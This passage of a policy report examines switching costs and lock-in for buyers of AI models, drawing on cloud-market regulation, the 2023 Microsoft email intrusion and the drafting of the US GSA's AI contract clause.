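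So the buyer pays for a good part of a move even if it never changes developer.

| What the buyer has to do | Newer model, same developer | Model from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite prompts | Some | Usually more |
| Repeat safety tests | Yes | Yes |
| Teach staff the model's new mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the software connection | A little | More, unless a routing layer handles it |
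| Review security and agree data terms | Rarely | Yes |
| Rebuild agent state | Sometimes | Yes |

A model's retirement is therefore a good moment to bargain, if the buyer has time to test a competitor's model alongside the replacement. The hospital needs six months for a full validation. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, which is just enough. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. With only 60 days, the hospital will probably take Anthropic's own replacement, test it as well as it can, and have no credible alternative to bargain with. Longer notice is itself a safety term, and it also makes other safety terms easier to negotiate.

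### Lindy and other companies that moved

In June 2026 the startup Lindy moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model. Flo Crivello, who runs Lindy, told Michigan Public that Anthropic had been the company's largest expense, "more than payroll" for a staff of over two dozen, and that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper. An American company hosts the model in the United States, according to The Decoder.

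Quartz (2026) reports that Crivello expected the move to save millions of dollars within months, so the migration must have cost much less than that. Lindy is almost the ideal case for switching because it spent heavily on models for its size, it writes its own software, and a cheaper model that was good enough greatly improved its finances.

Other companies have moved more cautiously. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to reduce costs. Ten days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Airbnb and Siemens were experimenting with Chinese models for their daily operations. According to Quartz, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 joined Claude and ChatGPT among the five most used models at LaunchLemonade, which runs an agent platform for regulated industries. Its customers seem to have added a model without giving up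 the ones they had.

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) presents both as attempts to keep customers who were leaving for Chinese competitors. This is good evidence that customers who can leave have leverage, and that their leverage also helps the customers who stay. But these customers used their leverage to get lower prices. Crivello said that Lindy would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices, which gave Anthropic no reason to offer Lindy better incident reports.

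### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

Dunham (2026) reports in *The case for keeping your AI options open* that Michael Pelosi, an executive at the Canadian developer Cohere, has used the "Anthropic suspension" as a warning about relying on a few AI suppliers. Cohere competes with Anthropic, so Pelosi has an interest in the warning, but the suspension did happen and surprised many people.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both off for everyone in response. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic restored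 customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, so the suspension lasted 19 days.

The episode is a reason to prepare for losing a model overnight, but it is little evidence of what changing developers costs. Anthropic kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, so customers could switch to one of those without changing developers. A second model that the buyer had already tested on the same job would have helped a great deal, whereas a clause requiring 60 days' notice would not have, because Anthropic didn't choose the date. If the second model comes from another developer, it also gives the buyer some leverage by making the threat to leave more believable.

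### Would removing Chinese models take years?

Lindy left Claude quickly, but a warning from Congress suggests that other switches could take far longer. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It says that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they have a reason to stress how hard a later removal would be. Their estimate is also a prediction, since nobody has yet tried to remove the models.

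Changing models could still be slow for the country as a whole, even if a company like Lindy can do it quickly. Lindy knew which model it was using, but other businesses may depend on a Chinese model without having chosen one. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, so Cursor's customers may be in this position. To remove the model, someone first has to discover that it is there. Cursor then has to build a replacement, and its customers have to test it.

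Downloaded models also have no retirement date. A hospital that pays for access to Claude has to move to a new model every year or so, whereas one that runs its own copy of an open model can keep it for a decade, adding fine-tuning and connections over that time. No developer can exploit the second hospital by raising the price or withdrawing the model, but the hospital also has no service provider that owes it incident reports.

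### Which uses are hard to move

On OpenRouter, a frontier version's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks. Zhang and colleagues found that this takes 22 weeks for legal work and 38 for health, while translation showed no decline during the first year. The slower decline in health than in programming is weak evidence that medical users are more tied to their models, because translation must be among the easiest jobs to move. Demirer and colleagues found that translation customers use some of the least capable models, so they may stay because a better one would do little for them.

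Still, the evidence is good enough to say that buyers are not very tied to one model for ordinary programming or bulk text work, such as summarising documents or sorting emails. They can see fairly quickly whether a new model is worse, and big users recover the cost of switching almost at once. Companies are hardly tied at all for applications they have not yet built. Lower switching costs wouldn't help a buyer that stays because one model is clearly the best for its task.

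Two kinds of use seem tied to their model's developer. The first is long-running agents whose memory the developer stores, which are probably becoming more common. The second is uses that need formal validation and cost little to run, such as the hospital's triage assistant. We can be only modestly confident about the second kind, because health makes up only 0.8% of the OpenRouter traffic that Zhang and colleagues could classify, and hospitals with negotiated contracts don't appear in that data.

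The integrator can recover the cost of switching much faster than the hospital can. If it serves 300 hospitals that each use $5,000 of the model a month, it spends $1.5m a month, and switching to a competitor that was 90% cheaper would save enough to cover a $200,000 validation in less than five days. Each hospital would still have to check the new model on its own patients.

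## What locked-in cloud customers obtained from their suppliers

Businesses were renting computers from cloud providers long before they rented frontier models. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. By comparison, 11% of teams in Menlo's survey had changed AI developer. The two figures measure different things, but cloud customers clearly switch less. If lock-in stops customers from obtaining safety improvements, the effect should be easiest to see among cloud customers.

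### What the British investigation found

The CMA examined infrastructure services (rented processing, storage and networking) and the tools customers use to build software on them. British customers spent £10.5 billion on both in 2024. Microsoft and AWS each had 30% to 40% of infrastructure services across the UK and the European Economic Area. Google came third with 5% to 10%.

Microsoft and AWS had also earned returns well above their cost of capital, the return that investors require, for several years. Strong competition would normally bring such returns down. The CMA attributes much of their persistence to the enormous cost of building data centres, which keeps new competitors out, and says barriers to switching make this problem worse.

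One of those barriers is the egress fee, which matters most to small customers and those who store a lot of data. For others it may be minor. If a company would have to spend £400,000 on engineering and testing to change provider, plus £20,000 on egress fees, abolishing the fees would cut the cost of moving by less than 5%. A film archive with a simple website and a large video collection might save most of its moving cost.

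Many companies that switch providers also have to rework their software, because each provider's services have their own features and interfaces. Their engineers have to learn the new provider's system.

Microsoft's software licences are a further obstacle. Customers can run programs such as Windows Server on competing clouds, but AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for its software than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers, and they pass on at least part of the difference to their customers. Besanson models a similar situation, in which a company sells an essential input to its own competitors. The CMA's finding is much stronger evidence than Besanson's illustrative figures, because the CMA compared real prices and estimated the competitors' profit margins.

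Both companies rejected the decision. AWS said that it "disregards clear evidence of robust competition", according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*.

### What customers got without leaving

Customers told the CMA that their providers gave them quality and innovation. Prices rose for some services and fell for others. The CMA also looked at committed-spend agreements, in which a customer promises to spend a minimum amount with one provider. It concluded that these agreements, though widespread, were not harming competition, because other providers can compete against them profitably.

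This is better treatment than the simplest version of lock-in theory predicts. One likely reason is that British spending on cloud services rose by nearly 30% a year from 2020, so providers were always competing for new work, and existing customers could use the features built to win it. The CMA still thinks customers would do better with more competition. It calculated that prices 5% too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year, but this was an illustration, not an estimate of the actual overcharge.

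New customers can compare prices and database speeds before they sign, but they can't see how well a provider guards its secret keys. By 2023, Microsoft had failed to protect one of its keys properly.

### How the State Department caught the intruders

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading the email of American officials who dealt with China. The US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate. The Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese state. The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

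The hackers got in with a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server admits anyone whose token has a valid signature, so the hackers could use the stolen key to make their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for company and government mailboxes too.

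That flaw began with customers' request for a common service that listed the current keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft built one, but did not properly update the software that had to tell the two kinds of key apart. Customers had no way of noticing the resulting security hole.

On 15 June the State Department's security staff noticed unusual activity in its mail systems. The next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule analysed MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for its premium audit service. The State Department had the log because it had bought the more expensive G5 licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had done the same. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department.

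The Commerce Department had a much harder time. Microsoft told it on 23 June that hackers had been in its email, and then switched on the premium logs. These covered only later activity, because Microsoft had not collected the earlier data for customers without the licence. Microsoft at first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but logs it provided later showed that the hackers had first got in on 6 June. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims had no such logs either.

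A right to logs is therefore much less useful if it begins after something has gone wrong. A hospital that wants to find out why its triage assistant sent a patient home needs the assistant's logs from the first day of use.

Customers also needed staff who could read the log. The State Department's staff had three years' experience of tracking unusual access to mailboxes, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail and that smaller ones would find it difficult. Still, when the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) imitated the attack, it concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log.

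The State Department's experience supports the idea that a locked-in customer can still buy an inexpensive safety term. But its purchase also protected the other 21 organisations, whose email the hackers could otherwise have kept reading for longer. Those organisations had presumably weighed the premium service's price only against its value to themselves, as the logistics company did with the monitor.

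### Why Microsoft stopped charging for the logs

Customers still had to pay for the log in June 2023. Microsoft stopped charging extra for detailed security logging within nine months of the intrusion, by the date of the Cyber Safety Review Board's report (20 March 2024).

Customers' threats to leave probably had little to do with what they obtained from Microsoft. The CMA found that Microsoft had significant market power over its productivity suites, the packages that include Office and email, because customers were unable or unwilling to switch. The Commerce Department responded to the intrusion by turning on Microsoft's premium logging, which suggests that it expected to stay. Without outside pressure, the intrusion might even have helped Microsoft sell more G5 licences.

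Embarrassment is a better explanation. Microsoft's own failures had let the hackers in, and a customer detected them using a log that most other victims lacked because it cost extra. Microsoft would have struggled to defend that in public.

Government pressure could explain the change as well as the embarrassment could, and the two are hard to separate. The US government was a victim of the intrusion, a very large customer and the investigator. CISA had to tell federal agencies with the G5 service to look for the hackers in this log, which made the gap obvious to every agency without the service. The Board's recommendation that detailed logging should be free cannot have caused the change, because it came later. The timing suggests a mixture of public and official pressure, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

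The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider itself, keep the logs for at least six months and charge nothing extra for them. At the time, neither Microsoft nor its competitors offered such logs for every kind of important data.

The Board's own influence is easier to trace in a dispute over what Microsoft told its customers. On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, and it admitted this to the Board in November. It did not correct the explanation publicly until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. For six months customers had been judging their own risks from a mistaken account, and they could hardly have complained because they didn't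 know it was wrong. The Board could press for a correction because it had access to the company and knew about the error.

But lock-in can't explain why Microsoft's protections were weaker than its competitors'. Google had rebuilt its identity system after an intrusion in 2009 so that it could check whether it had issued a token. AWS required each request to carry a signature that authorised only that specific action. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that such controls could have blocked or exposed the attack, though it relied largely on what these companies told it. The board blamed Microsoft's security culture for the failure to adopt them.

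The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft both had significant market power in cloud services, yet AWS seems to have protected its customers better on this point. Suppliers with similar power over their customers can therefore offer very different levels of safety. Few customers could have known before the intrusion which supplier was safer, so the better protection at AWS and Google put little pressure on Microsoft to match it.

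### Making it cheaper to leave

The EU's Data Act, in force since January 2024, bans cloud switching charges from January 2027 and limits them to the provider's costs until then. By mid-March 2024 the largest providers, Google, AWS and Microsoft, were already letting departing customers transfer their data out for free, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*.

The Act also helps customers who use several clouds and those who want to prepare for a later move. Since September 2025, Microsoft has offered to transfer data between its cloud and others at cost, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). AWS has published a register of the formats in which customers can export their data from more than 200 services. Engineers can use it to find out what a move would involve before their company commits to one.

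In Britain, the CMA's investigators had recommended a formal process that could have led to binding rules for AWS and Microsoft. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided to accept voluntary commitments from the two companies instead, and progress since then has been uneven.

| Barrier | What AWS and Microsoft committed to | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fees for customers who leave | No fee for at least 180 days, even if the customer moves only one service | The customer still pays for engineering and testing |
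| Egress fees for using several clouds | Charge no more than cost | Some fees remain |
| Separate networks | Connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's | Connections to smaller providers |
| Different interfaces | Consider requests for better links, and extend new EU standards to British customers | Managing log-ins across clouds, and moving systems without extra work |
| Microsoft's software licences | No material progress | The CMA is using a separate investigation |

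The longer period for free egress helps customers with complicated moves. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and AWS 90. A hospital that needs six months to test a new system could now take its data out gradually without losing the exemption.

Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are "difficult to enforce", according to The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Kip Meek, who had chaired the CMA's investigation, called its decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". Hansford is right about promises made to a regulator, but AWS and Microsoft also agreed to write their egress policies into British customers' contracts, which those customers can enforce even if the CMA loses interest. AWS's new terms apply automatically.

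Customers won these terms through a kind of joint bargaining, in which the threat came from a regulator, the CMA, rather than from individual customers threatening to leave. The CMA asked customers and smaller providers what would help them, took their specific requests to AWS and Microsoft, and kept the option of a formal investigation if talks failed. The 180-day period is now the same for a hospital with one cloud account as for a bank.

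The EU has since moved towards compelling suppliers to make switching easier. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Microsoft's Azure under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest digital platforms. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission gives the difficulty of switching as one of its reasons. The companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that they must make data easier to move and let customers switch between the software services offered through their clouds, and that the Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is still investigating how well the law suits cloud services.

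### Has switching increased?

There is no good evidence yet that the commitments have given customers more choice. In March 2026 the CMA said their effect on choice "remains to be seen". In October it found that AWS and Microsoft had both dropped the fees for customers who move their data to another provider and had begun connecting their data centres to competitors' (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*). These changes don't show how many customers moved. A month later the CMA was still asking software developers how easily they could switch (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*). AWS and Microsoft have promised to give the CMA figures on how many customers use the new schemes, and its next update is due in spring 2027.

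There is some reason to doubt that free egress leads many customers to switch. The early offers had been available for more than a year when the CMA reported that fewer than 1% of customers switched annually, though some of its data may be older than the offers. Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that abolishing the fees does no harm but does little for competition, and they want lawmakers to address how large providers bundle their products. The hypothetical company that would save £20,000 out of £420,000 shows why they may be right about most customers.

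A low switching rate wouldn't prove that the remedies had failed, however, because providers might respond to easier switching by offering better terms, and fewer customers would then want to leave. The CMA would learn more by also checking what customers obtain when they renew. A customer that can get longer log storage by mentioning a competitor's offer has gained leverage without switching.

### How far the comparison carries to AI models

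Stored data matters less when a customer changes models than when it changes cloud providers. A million triage conversations of 10 kilobytes each would come to only 10 gigabytes, so abolishing egress fees would save the hospital almost nothing. The exception is data that a competitor's model can't use at all, such as encrypted agent state, which would require rules on formats rather than fees.

Changes in behaviour matter much more when a customer switches AI models than when it switches cloud providers. When a company moves a database from AWS to Azure, the same query should return the same records, and a short program can check thousands of queries overnight. Two AI models can give different advice about the same chest pain, and both answers may sound reasonable, so a clinician has to decide whether either is dangerous.

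This makes the European remedies a poor template for AI. Even if every developer had to hand over a customer's data free of charge and in a standard format, the hospital's largest cost would remain. More time to switch would help the hospital more. If the 180 days in the British commitments applied to models, it could run the old assistant while it tested a new one. Anthropic's minimum notice is only 60 days.

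AI customers are better placed in another respect. A company can leave a working database with the same cloud provider for many years and may never have a reason to compare providers, whereas AI customers have a reason to do so each time a developer retires their model. They are therefore probably less locked in than the 1% switching rate in cloud computing suggests.

The logging case applies well to AI, because a developer could reserve logs for premium customers, as Microsoft did. An AI buyer whose routing layer keeps its own logs is safer than the Commerce Department was, but still can't see inside the developer's systems. Microsoft told Commerce that some of what it knew about the intrusion came from logs that only Microsoft's internal teams could see, and Commerce had to ask for some of them. A hospital would be in the same position if someone tampered with a model before it reached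 the hospital's software.

Cloud lock-in may also begin to limit customers' choice of AI models directly. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers and played only a small part in customers' choice of cloud. By December 2026 the European Commission thought that AWS's and Microsoft's large investments in AI were reinforcing customers' dependence on the two companies.

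Office software could have a similar effect. The CMA has proposed special regulatory status for Microsoft's business software, and one of the first things it wants to check is whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot, according to Stanciuc. Microsoft says that its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others. The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). If competing assistants can't work properly with Word and Outlook, a hospital that chose Microsoft's office software twenty years ago may, in effect, have to use Microsoft's AI too.

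## What the US government obtained in its contract terms for language models

Cloud customers mostly got better terms after an intrusion or an intervention by a regulator. In 2026 the US government tried to get its terms for AI in advance by writing one clause that suppliers would have to accept to sell through GSA, its central purchasing agency. GSA released two drafts and a final text within seven months. Most contract negotiations are private, but comparing these texts shows what a very large buyer asked for and what it gave up.

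### One clause instead of fifty negotiations

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and purchasing, told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to avoid depending on a single AI vendor by writing protections into their contracts, such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and transparent pricing. Agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. They also need enough documentation from vendors to follow the government's separate risk rules for high-impact AI, meaning systems that largely determine decisions about people's rights or safety.

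These instructions bind agencies, not suppliers, so each agency still had to negotiate the terms itself. Suppose fifty agencies each bring a supplier $2m of margin, and each wants to run its own tests on the live system. Making such tests possible would cost the supplier $20m. An agency that negotiates alone puts only $2m of the supplier's margin at risk, so the supplier will refuse, and can probably satisfy the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) with a discount. If all fifty contracts must allow the tests, refusing puts $100m at risk, and no contracting officer can trade the term away. A bank gains bargaining power in the same way when its regulator forbids it to sign a contract without a safety term.

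GSA can come close to this because other agencies order through contracts that it has already negotiated. The law firm Alston & Bird says GSA intended the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers. The March 2026 draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would override a seller's own terms, even ones the government had already accepted. The law firm Bradley (2026) reported that the plan that spring was to send all companies already in the catalogue the same amendment at once and give them 60 days to accept it.

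The March draft partly undid this by letting an agency and its contractor agree, when the agency placed an order, to revise the paragraphs on licensing, privacy controls, data portability and changes to the model. A supplier could therefore have accepted the clause and then asked each agency to weaken it, which would have brought back the fifty negotiations. GSA removed this option from the June draft, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Any adjustment would now need the contracting officer's written authorisation.

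### What changed between March and October

In its opening demand, the March draft, GSA sought an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The draft also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA released it soon after the Pentagon had demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes".

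The ban on refusals would not have required suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A model can refuse because its developer trained it to, or because a separate filter or usage rule blocks the request. GSA's draft seems to have left trained refusals alone while stopping the supplier from enforcing its own filters and rules. Yet the draft also required the contractor to report any change that weakened safety guardrails.

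GSA dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals from its second draft, published on 17 June. Under this draft, the government could use a model only for the work described in the contract, and only with its commercially available features. Pullin and colleagues had flagged both March provisions as among the biggest concerns for contractors using models with built-in guardrails.

GSA issued the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies only when the government is buying AI, so it normally doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of a chatbot, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA's June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools if the language model is a material feature, according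 to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An assistant built into office software could well be covered.

The safety terms changed less than the licence did.

| Safety term | March draft | June draft | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditable summaries of the system's steps | Required | Kept | Only for steps the system performs and records | Weakened |
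| Access to a replacement model before the old one goes | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor, with reasonable efforts | No change reported | Same periods, with a looser duty if another company controls the retirement | Weakened |
| Notice of weaker guardrails or less truthful output | Within 7 days of identifying it | Kept, with leeway in emergencies | Within 7 days | Survived |
| Notice of planned material changes | 30 days ahead | Kept | Not confirmed | Uncertain |
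| Security incident reports | Within 72 hours, then daily updates | Kept | Not confirmed | Uncertain |
| Government tests of the live system | At any time, with tools from the contractor | Kept | Right kept, but only best efforts to supply the tools | Weakened |
| Documents on testing and known limits | On request, if they already exist | Source code, weights and trade secrets excluded | Some documents and testing methods still available on request | Weakened |
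| Right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | No change reported | At any time | Strengthened |

The two uncertain rows concern the 30-day notice and incident reports. Will's account of the final clause covers the seven-day notice but not the 30-day one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), which recommends parts of the clause to private buyers, doesn't cover the 30-day notice either. The final text gives suppliers 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. This is a poor substitute for incident reports, because a supplier could be hacked even if it had followed every rule. Many cloud suppliers would still have to report incidents under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, whose procedures already took priority in the March draft.

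It is similarly hard to tell whether the final terms kept the portability provisions. In March, GSA wanted suppliers to use open formats and to let agencies export their conversations, documents and knowledge bases in a form other systems could read. Pullin and colleagues don't list this among the requirements kept in June, and Zava doesn't include it among the terms worth copying from the final text.

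The weaker summary requirement is easier to explain. The leading developers encrypt their models' reasoning, so a company that builds on those models can't give an agency a record of it. Under the final clause, summaries need only cover actions that the system records, such as which model handled a request, which sources it retrieved and who reviewed the data. Zava points out that the clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An official investigating why an agent rejected a benefits claim could see that it had consulted an out-of-date rule, but might not learn why it had ignored a newer one.

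Limiting the duty to what a system records also gives suppliers a reason to record less. GSA partly dealt with this. If a required capability doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor must make its best efforts to develop it and provide some interim means. Zava advises asking for a summary during the pilot to see what is missing.

### Who objected, and on what grounds

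Industry criticised the March draft for its scope, its licence and its ban on foreign AI components. GSA had also issued the draft through a routine update to the supply catalogue, not formal rulemaking, and at first allowed only two weeks for comments (JD Supra, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*). The agency later extended the deadline to 3 April. The June draft drew more than 75 further comments (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

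The most common complaint about the June draft was that it made companies answer for things they didn't control. Palantir, whose software lets government customers work with other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for how someone else's AI behaves. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, also arguing that the agency lacked authority to make one for the whole government. Nvidia objected that the draft would have placed duties on the publisher of an open-weight model, even though the publisher might never see any government data. Such a publisher often has no contract with anyone in the supply chain and so could not accept those duties, which would have shut its model out of government work. Microsoft was also worried about how the rule would treat open and third-party models.

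In July, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, had signed a letter defending open-weight models, partly on the grounds that they help users avoid lock-in to a single provider. The letter was self-interested, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, but it was right about lock-in. If GSA had excluded open-weight publishers, agencies would have had fewer alternatives to the closed developers, and the policy would have worsened the lock-in it was partly intended to prevent.

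Trade associations made the complaint about control more specific. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members account for a significant share of GSA's contract sales. Will quotes the Coalition's warning that contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality, stop its developer's staff from reviewing content, or compel the developer to disclose intermediate steps. The Professional Services Council (PSC), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. It also called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable (PSC, 2026).

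Cost was therefore part of the objections, but the companies mostly described it as the cost of getting others to comply. Trade secrets were an earlier concern. The June draft stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes this as a direct response to industry's worries about the March version. Outside auditors may need access to such material to examine a model in depth. But in March GSA had asked only for existing commercial documents, so the exclusion removed little that GSA had clearly demanded.

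Some companies also warned that they might have to look for government work outside GSA. This threat is milder than refusing to sell to the government at all, but it is believable because agencies can buy through other contracts. If enough suppliers left, GSA's catalogue would lose some of the pooled demand that gave the clause its force.

Civil liberties groups objected instead to the requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles". A presidential order obliges agencies to buy only models that comply with these principles, so GSA couldn't drop the requirement. Under the March draft, contractors had only to make commercial efforts to keep models truthful and free of "ideological dogma", but the June draft required them to "ensure" this. The final text requires only reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington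 University, responded "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation finds this alarming because nobody has defined the term.

GSA conceded a good deal to most of these critics. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and in the final text they largely do. Palantir had wanted the clause withdrawn, but GSA kept it, and the main contractor is still responsible for carrying it out. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought several provisions could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

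### A 200-person firm between the agency and the developer

The complaint about control is about flow-down, the passing of the government's contract terms from a contractor to its suppliers. Suppose a 200-person firm wins a $2m order to build an assistant that answers veterans' questions about their benefits. The firm uses a closed frontier model and has accepted the developer's standard terms online. The agency can negotiate with the firm, but the firm is far too small a customer to negotiate with the developer.

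Under the March draft, the firm would have been responsible for the developer's compliance with the whole clause. One rule limited human access to government data to what was strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents, and required each access to be logged where the government could see it. Developers' staff sometimes read conversations their systems have flagged as possible misuse. If a developer did this under its ordinary policy, the firm could have been in breach without knowing it.

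The clause overrode conflicting commercial terms, but this wouldn't have helped the firm much, because the override settled only what the firm owed the agency. A developer that had never signed the clause could carry on as before, leaving the firm with obligations to the agency that no one had agreed to help it meet. Bradley advised contractors to check every licence and API agreement for conflicts before accepting, and doubted that 60 days was long enough.

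In June, GSA tried to divide the responsibility more precisely by defining four roles, each with its own shorter clause: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it to a task, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. The 200-person firm would have been both integrator and service provider, and it would have had to get the developer and the cloud host to accept the clauses for their roles. The duties now suited the companies better, but the firm had no more power than before to impose them. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) observe in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties reached companies outside the main contract, and Pullin and colleagues add that some of those companies might not know they were supporting a federal project.

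The final clause deals with the problem mainly by requiring less. GSA dropped the four roles, and only suppliers that handle government data now have to accept the clause. The firm must use "best efforts" when it chooses and oversees those suppliers, and it can show that it complied by providing their written attestations and a record of its own checks. If the developer decides to retire the model, the firm must pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to offer the replacement as soon as it can.

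The final terms also limit what a contractor could owe if the government ends its contract for breaking the unbiased AI principles. Under the March terms, the contractor would have owed reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap. The June draft left the contracting officer to set a cap. The final terms set it at 25% of the affected order, so the firm could owe at most $500,000 on its $2m order.

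Whether the firm still needs the developer's agreement depends on where the model runs. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the publisher never receives the veterans' questions, so its agreement isn't needed. With a closed model, the questions go to computers belonging to the developer or a cloud host, and whichever of them handles the questions has to accept the relevant duties. GSA has therefore solved Nvidia's problem more fully than the small firm's.

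This relief can leave the agency without early warning of a change, because the firm may have met its duty by asking the developer to promise notice, even if the developer refuses. GSA could avoid this problem by negotiating with developers itself. It already has direct agreements with several of them, and if Anthropic or OpenAI promised to give notice on every federal project, hundreds of small contractors would not have to ask separately. A developer could also publish one standard set of federal terms, as Cloudflare did for European financial rules.

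### Terms that protect the government and terms that protect the public

Most of the clause concerns the government's own interests, as its title suggests. The June version is called "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". Suppliers may not train their models on government data, must keep it separate from other customers' data, and must delete it when the contract ends. These terms are sensible for any large customer, but they do little to protect third parties whom a model might harm.

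Some of these terms could hinder safety, because a developer that can't read suspicious conversations will find it harder to notice when someone inside an agency is misusing the model. The final text lets companies that provide security and maintenance see government data where the contract makes this necessary, which may be enough to let them review those conversations.

The data terms also reduce lock-in less than one might expect. In the March draft, the government owned any version of a model that a contractor had fine-tuned for it, but the contractor or developer kept the base model. An agency can't take a tuned closed model to a competitor, so ownership mainly stops the supplier from reusing the work. Under the final clause, the supplier deletes fine-tuned weights at the end of the contract unless the government directs otherwise in writing, so an agency that could run the model elsewhere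 would have to ask for the weights before then.

The government also wanted to favor domestic suppliers, which probably weakened its bargaining position. The March draft banned foreign AI systems and components. Cheap Chinese models were about to push American developers into a price war, and the ban would have removed that pressure from federal sales. From June onwards, GSA wanted contractors to "maximize" their use of American models but allowed some low-risk foreign components. The final text relaxes the foreign-control rules for models whose developers publish everything, including the training data, but not for models whose developers publish only the weights. There may be good security reasons for such rules, but they leave agencies with fewer suppliers they can threaten to switch to.

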